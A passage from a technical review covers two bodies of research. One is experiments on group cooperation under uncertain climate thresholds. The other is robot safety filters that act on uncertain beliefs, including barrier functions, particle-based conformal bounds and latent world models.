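| Level already safe | Single owner goes to | Risk | Ten users go to | Risk |
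|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6 | 53% | 76.3 | 76% |
| 20 | 52.1 | 40% | 71.1 | 64% |
| 40 | 51.6 | 19% | 65.8 | 43% |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

When the safe level is 70, nobody wants to be the first to exceed it, even though nobody knows where the threshold is. This restraint depends on trust, because there is always a second equilibrium in which everyone expects the others to take as much as they can and does the same.

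Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a harder situation, in which the group starts on the dangerous side and must pay to reach safety. They had 400 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

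When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. Another ten groups all succeeded when the threshold was again 150 but the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. When the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, nine of ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the tenth had a 7% chance. These ten groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77.

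An uncertain threshold fails to deter because belief risk is smooth, so no individual's contribution changes the risk much. With a known threshold, the 150th chip saves its buyer €15. With a range of 100 chips, each chip inside the range lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer, or €0.20 including the €0.05 that every chip pays. The cheap chips bring the group only to 100, and each chip beyond that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so a single player with the whole group's money would buy all 200.

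The same reasoning predicts how wide the range can be before cooperation should break down. A €1 chip pays for itself only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups for each.

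| Threshold | Value of a further chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 (150th chip) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, whereas every group in the 140–160 condition suffered it. Widening the range by ten chips changed the outcome, as the theory predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, which means they don't count as a replication.

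Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) provide an independent test in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, and also ask whether a warning can help a group that didn't know the threshold at the start to avoid catastrophe. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning before round 6 that narrowed the range.

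| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the number of groups reaching $120 is less certain, because with only ten groups per condition, the difference between three and seven groups could be due to chance. The wider warning had no reliable effect.

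People also cooperated much more than pure self-interest predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that selfish players facing the full range would have contributed about $11 per group instead of $101. They also cite earlier experiments in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold. An uncertain threshold therefore has some deterrent effect, though a weaker one than a known threshold.

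Even with the narrower warning, only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss. That required $22 per player, but players contributed $20.70 on average.

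## Robot experiments with beliefs and hidden hazards

A robot has to apply its risk limit many times a second, usually to an action that another part of its software has already chosen. A safety filter checks that action and changes it only if it is too dangerous. Engineers have tested such filters on drones, underwater robots and robot arms that can't fully observe the hazard. How well a filter works depends on how a new measurement changes the belief and on whether the belief includes the hazard.

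### Overriding a planned action

Suppose for a moment that the walker can see the cliff. Let h be the distance that remains to the edge. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

for some positive constant γ, so the distance may shrink no faster than γ times its present value. With γ = 1 per second, the walker may approach at 4 units per second from 4 units away, but at only 0.1 units per second from 0.1 units away, and never reaches the edge. If some available action always satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the planned action. Far from the edge, this is usually the planned action itself. Other filters switch to a backup action, such as braking, whenever the planned one fails the check.

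A robot that can't observe its state can't compute h. In 2019, Ahmadi and colleagues applied the idea to beliefs instead of states. They look for a function of the belief and time that is negative at the starting belief, positive at any belief whose risk exceeds the limit at a chosen time, and never increases from one step to the next. If they find one, the belief's risk can't exceed the limit at that time. This method proves safety in advance but does not correct an unsafe action. It is also strict, because the function must not increase after any possible observation, however unlikely. A sensor like the walker's warning device, which can raise the believed risk from 1% to 50%, would rule out a proof for a 10% limit, even though the device makes the walker safer.

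Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, built a filter that corrects the actions of robots whose belief about their own position is normally distributed. Near a wall, their barrier function is the estimated distance to the wall minus a multiple of the standard deviation s. For a 1% limit the multiple is 2.33, so the function reaches zero where the walker in the fog would stop. Between measurements, the estimate and s change predictably, so the filter can treat them as an ordinary known state.

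A small drone flew 20 times through a U-shaped corridor in which the quality of its position readings changed from one segment to the next. It never hit anything when its safety filter accounted for uncertainty about its position, but a filter that trusted the estimated position did not keep it safe. In another flight, the drone could measure only its velocity, so its position uncertainty kept growing, and a human operator tried to steer it out of a permitted box. As the uncertainty grew, the first filter pushed the drone further toward the middle of the box, and it stayed inside.

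### Counting particles

A normal distribution describes some beliefs poorly. A robot that bumps into something in the dark may be at the left wall or the right wall, but a normal distribution fitted to both possibilities would be centered in the middle of the room. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova therefore represent the belief by thousands of particles, each a guess at the complete true state. Between measurements, every particle moves as the robot would move from that state, with its own random disturbances. When a measurement arrives, the program copies the particles that fit it well and drops most of those that don't.

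Each particle is either safe or unsafe, and the belief risk is the share that are unsafe. The filter records how close each particle has come to the hazard since the last measurement and ranks the particles by this distance. Suppose there are 1,000 particles and the risk limit is 1% for each interval between measurements. If the particles are independent draws from the same distribution as the true state, the true state is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. So if the 991 safest particles have all stayed safe, the true state has stayed safe with probability at least 991/1,001, or just over 99%. This is an example of conformal prediction, which gives such bounds without assuming any particular shape for the distribution.

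The filter then looks for the action closest to the planned one that satisfies the barrier condition for all 991 particles. It ignores the other nine, even if the action would be catastrophic in the states they represent.

The guarantee covers every moment of the interval because the ranking uses each particle's closest approach. Over M intervals the risks accumulate, so a total limit of δ requires a limit for each interval of

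1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M).

For a total of 1% over 50 intervals, this is 0.02%, and the conformal argument then needs about 5,000 particles. (The paper prints 1 − δ^(1/M) instead. With the same numbers, that formula would allow a risk of almost 9% per interval and guarantee only a 1% chance of staying safe throughout.)

Two other conditions matter in practice. At every moment, some action must satisfy all the constraints, and the particles must be draws from the true belief. The second condition holds only approximately with a finite number of particles, and it fails if the model of the robot or its sensors is wrong.

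### When a measurement makes a safe belief unsafe

To extend the guarantee beyond one interval, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova assume that a belief within the risk limit just before a measurement is still within it just after. They report no violations of this assumption in their simulations or experiments. But the assumption can't hold in general, because the expected risk after a measurement equals the risk before it. If a robot is exactly at its limit and a measurement could lower the risk, the same measurement could also raise it above the limit. The assumption is reasonable only if the robot stays well below its limit before informative measurements.

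In 2023, Vahs and colleagues calculated how often the risk exceeds its limit for normally distributed beliefs. In their example, the robot's risk is at the 1% limit, the variance of its position is 0.3, and the variance of the sensor's error is 0.1. The next measurement has a 9% chance of pushing the risk above the limit.

The robot has not moved at that moment, but the measurement shows that it was in more danger than it had computed. With a normal belief, the filter then steers the robot back within the limit, though this takes time. If the belief is represented by particles, some of the particles the filter has to keep safe may already be inside the hazard, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

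A reserve makes such jumps less harmful. In the example, the 1% limit requires a distance of 1.27 units from the wall. If the robot stays another 0.47 units away as a reserve, its risk before the measurement is 0.07%, and the chance that the measurement pushes it above 1% falls from 9% to 1%. In simulations of a robot passing an obstacle, one of 100 runs ended in a collision without the reserve and none did with it, but this difference is too small to prove much.

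*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reserve for particle beliefs about an unknown number of moving obstacles. In its model, the probability that no obstacle is closer than the safe distance is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of obstacles that close. A 5% limit on risk allows Λ to reach 0.051, and a 1% limit allows 0.010. If the filter enforces the 1% limit, a measurement can add up to 0.041 to Λ before the risk exceeds 5%. If the belief is exact, a risk of 1% has at most a one in five chance of jumping above 5%.

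The reserve has to recover before the next measurement, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that their controller does not enforce this. And no action at the moment of the measurement can fully compensate for an obstacle that suddenly appears nearby from behind a corner. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same difficulty for filters whose safe region depends on the latest sensor reading. The barrier condition applies between updates, but a new reading may shrink the safe region, so safety across updates needs further assumptions.

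Despite these gaps, a filter that uses the whole belief does much better than one that uses a single best guess. In one simulation by Han and colleagues, a robot had to keep four moving objects in view. It failed in 49 of 100 runs when the filter used the average position of each cluster of particles, and in 31 when it used the most probable particle. With the whole belief, it failed in five runs at a limit of 20% and in none at 1%. In another simulation, an obstacle moved straight toward the robot. It hit the robot in 64% of runs with a filter that ignored the obstacle's motion, and in at most 1% with the belief-based filter, which inferred the obstacle's velocity from successive positions. The team also drove an underwater robot at obstacles in a test tank, and the filter diverted it.

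### The best measurements are at the edge

Sometimes a robot can learn where it is only by going near the hazard. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova simulate this with a version of the standard light-dark problem. The robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 on a line, with equal probability. It has to get within one unit of zero and must never go to 10 or beyond. Its noisy position sensor is most accurate at 10, the boundary of the forbidden region.

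With a 1% limit, the robot may at first move only 0.2 units to the right, because a longer step would put more than 1% of its possible positions past the boundary. It can go further once measurements have ruled out the positions closest to the edge. Readings are better near the edge, so they then narrow the belief further and allow the robot to go closer.

The complete system has three parts. A simple controller heads for the goal as if the average of the particles were the true position. An information-gathering controller, trained by reinforcement learning, steers toward places where measurements will narrow the belief. The safety filter corrects the resulting action. The table shows the results of 100 runs with different combinations of these parts. In the second test, the robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna.

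| Controller | Light-dark: avoided the hazard | Light-dark: also reached the goal | Antenna: avoided the hazard | Antenna: also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information gathering | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Without the filter, information gathering was almost always fatal in the light-dark test, because it was trained only to narrow the belief and the best place to do that was at the edge. The filter alone was safe but of little use. In the antenna test, it left a robot that didn't know its position almost nowhere to go. The tree-search planners in the comparison handle all the objectives in one calculation. The best of them succeeded in 56% of the light-dark runs and none of the antenna runs.

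A perfect record over 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the record, because a risk limit of 1% per interval ensures only a 61% chance of avoiding the hazard over 50 measurements (ten seconds). The robot probably did better because it was at its risk limit for only a small part of each run.

In a third test, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Under the 1% limit it would not have moved from its starting belief, so Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova raised the limit to 10% per interval. Over 50 measurements, that guarantees a survival probability of only 0.5%. In simulation, the robot avoided the hazard in 97% of runs when its settings made it locate itself early. Settings that let it wait longer shortened the average path from 7.2 to 4.2 metres but lowered that share to 88%.

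The filter and the information-gathering controller can also block each other. In one run, the robot bumped into the right-hand wall and was left with several separate clusters of possible positions. The direct way to the goal would have taken many of the particles through the hazard, so the filter held the robot still. The team solved this by making the robot move in whichever direction is expected to give the most information when the belief has stopped improving for more than a second.

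They then ran the system on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate a spacecraft. It had a map but no cameras, and it could detect when it hit a wall. With 8,000 particles and a filter that ran 50 times a second, it bumped into the top wall to narrow its belief, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again to locate itself well enough to stop at a repair station. These demonstrations included too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

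### Enlarging the obstacles

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, keep the robot's true state safe using a single state estimate and a bound on its error, without computing a belief. To find the bound, they run the robot in advance where they can record its true state, and note the largest error in each run. With 500 runs and an allowance of 5%, the bound is the 476th smallest of these errors, which was 0.074 units in their simulation.

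The filter enlarges each obstacle by this amount, plus a small allowance for how much the error can grow between samples, so a radius of 2 units becomes about 2.07. If the estimated position stays outside the enlarged obstacle and the error stays within the bound, the true position stays outside the real obstacle. This holds for a whole run with probability at least 95%. One bound covers all the measurements in a run because it is based on each run's largest error, but the risk still accumulates across runs.

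The guarantee requires the new run to be statistically like the calibration runs, including in the filter used. The filter affects where the robot goes and therefore what errors it makes, so the engineer may have to repeat the calibration until the bound settles. Jahanshahi and Chen also assume known limits on the disturbances, the sensor noise and the speed at which the error can grow. The 95% is an average over runs, so the failure rate can be much higher in some situations if it is lower in others. They tested the method only in simulation and report that the robot did better than 95%, but they don't give a figure.

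Halving the largest estimation errors halves the enlargement from the calibrated bound. Jahanshahi and Chen note that when the error bound vanishes and the estimator behaves like the real system, their method becomes the standard filter for a fully known state, with no enlargement. The guarantee stays at 95% for a bound of any size, but a smaller enlargement leaves less room for errors that the calibration runs did not include, such as those of a sensor that has since deteriorated. The method treats every position within the bound as possible and never averages over them, so it doesn't rely on a smooth belief risk.

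### Beliefs that leave out the hazard

In all these experiments, a person decided which variables the belief should cover. Many newer robots learn their own description of the world instead. A latent world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change with the robot's actions. If a dangerous quantity doesn't show in the images, the latent state may leave it out. The robot then has no belief about that quantity, so uncertainty about it can't make the robot cautious.

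In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish an estimation gap, where the robot can't tell whether it is violating a safety constraint now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognize a failure once it has happened but can't predict it.

One experiment tested the estimation gap with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C, and an ordinary camera gives little indication of its temperature. The planned action was to leave the pan in place, and the filter had to lift it in time. Over 20 trials, a filter trained with a camera and an infrared sensor always lifted the pan. The camera-only filter failed to do so in 85% of trials.

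The camera-only filter often intervened well before the wax overheated, but the fallback behaviour it had learned was to leave the pan on the hotplate. A likely reason is that its world model did not predict the effect of lifting the pan correctly. In one sequence, the model still predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm lifted the pan. If a model predicts overheating whether or not the pan is lifted, a robot that learns from those predictions has no reason to lift it.

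In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A camera shows a spill clearly, but only after it has begun. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill less than a 20% chance for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this error only once.

Ignorance about the bottle's contents can't fully explain the low predictions. The bottle was empty in half of the training runs, so a correct belief based on the camera alone should put the probability of a spill at about 50% when the tilt is clearly steep enough to spill any contents, which is far above any sensible limit. The camera-only model had not learned to represent this uncertainty, which would have led to more cautious behavior.

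Kim and colleagues offer a test for each gap. The test for estimation gaps measures mutual information, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the current state is safe. They train a simple classifier on the model's encoding of each observation, and its errors give a lower bound on the mutual information. The table shows it as a share of the total uncertainty.

| | Camera | Infrared or touch | Both |
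|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: uncertainty removed | 22% | 80% | 85% |
| Wax: classifier accuracy | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Rice: uncertainty removed | 96% | 22% | 97% |

The camera's accuracy on the wax is 63% when safe and unsafe images count equally. Its raw accuracy is higher, at 87%, because most of the images were safe. On the rice, the camera does well even with equal weighting because its images show spills that have already happened.

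To find prediction gaps, the researchers had each model predict 16 steps ahead without new observations and compared its safety predictions with what happened. With the rice, both models were right about 98% of the time, so overall accuracy did not reveal the camera-only model's weakness. But when the two models disagreed, the camera-only model was right only 25% of the time with the rice and 6.5% with the wax.

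The remedy for the wax was to train a model to predict both camera and infrared images from camera images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared sensor on the robot. The camera images still didn't show how hot the wax was, so the filter intervened earlier on average, and at more variable temperatures, than the filter with the sensor.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the model unchanged and adjusted the predicted risk at which the filter intervenes. They used conformal prediction on the 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of them. This threshold was 2% for the camera-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill the rice 14% of the time. To be equally safe with less information, the camera-only filter had to block more harmless pours. With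 an empty bottle, it allowed 18% of pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

### Telling safe actions from dangerous ones

The number of safe actions a filter refuses also depends on what information its representation keeps. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same representation, the filter must allow an action in both or refuse it in both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to block every recorded dangerous one.

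Mootz and colleagues compared filters built on three representations in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. A block sits at a random place in the maze and shows up only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if it would make the ball touch the block or a wall, even with braking afterwards. The first filter used the planner's own latent state, the second used a latent state trained for planning and safety together, and the third had a separate network trained only to predict safety. All three were calibrated to miss about 2% of hazards.

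| | Planner's representation | Trained for both | Trained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards missed when the block was the cause | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended against a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |

With the representation built for safety, the filter rejected about half as many safe actions and missed hazards at nearly the same rate. The planner also reached as many goals as it did without a filter, when 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block.

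A filter can meet an average guarantee and still miss many hazards of one kind. The planner's representation barely encoded the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter that used this representation never both refused the dangerous action and allowed the safe one. The filter trained for safety did so in 86% of pairs. The first filter still met its 2% target because most hazards came from the walls, but it missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

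The advantage has limits. When Mootz and colleagues allowed the filters to miss 20% of hazards, all three refused about 4% of the safe actions. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% bound does not cover the actions a planner chooses. The filter trained for safety also had the most wall contacts of the three, perhaps partly because it let the ball keep moving, while the other two stopped the planner in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal.
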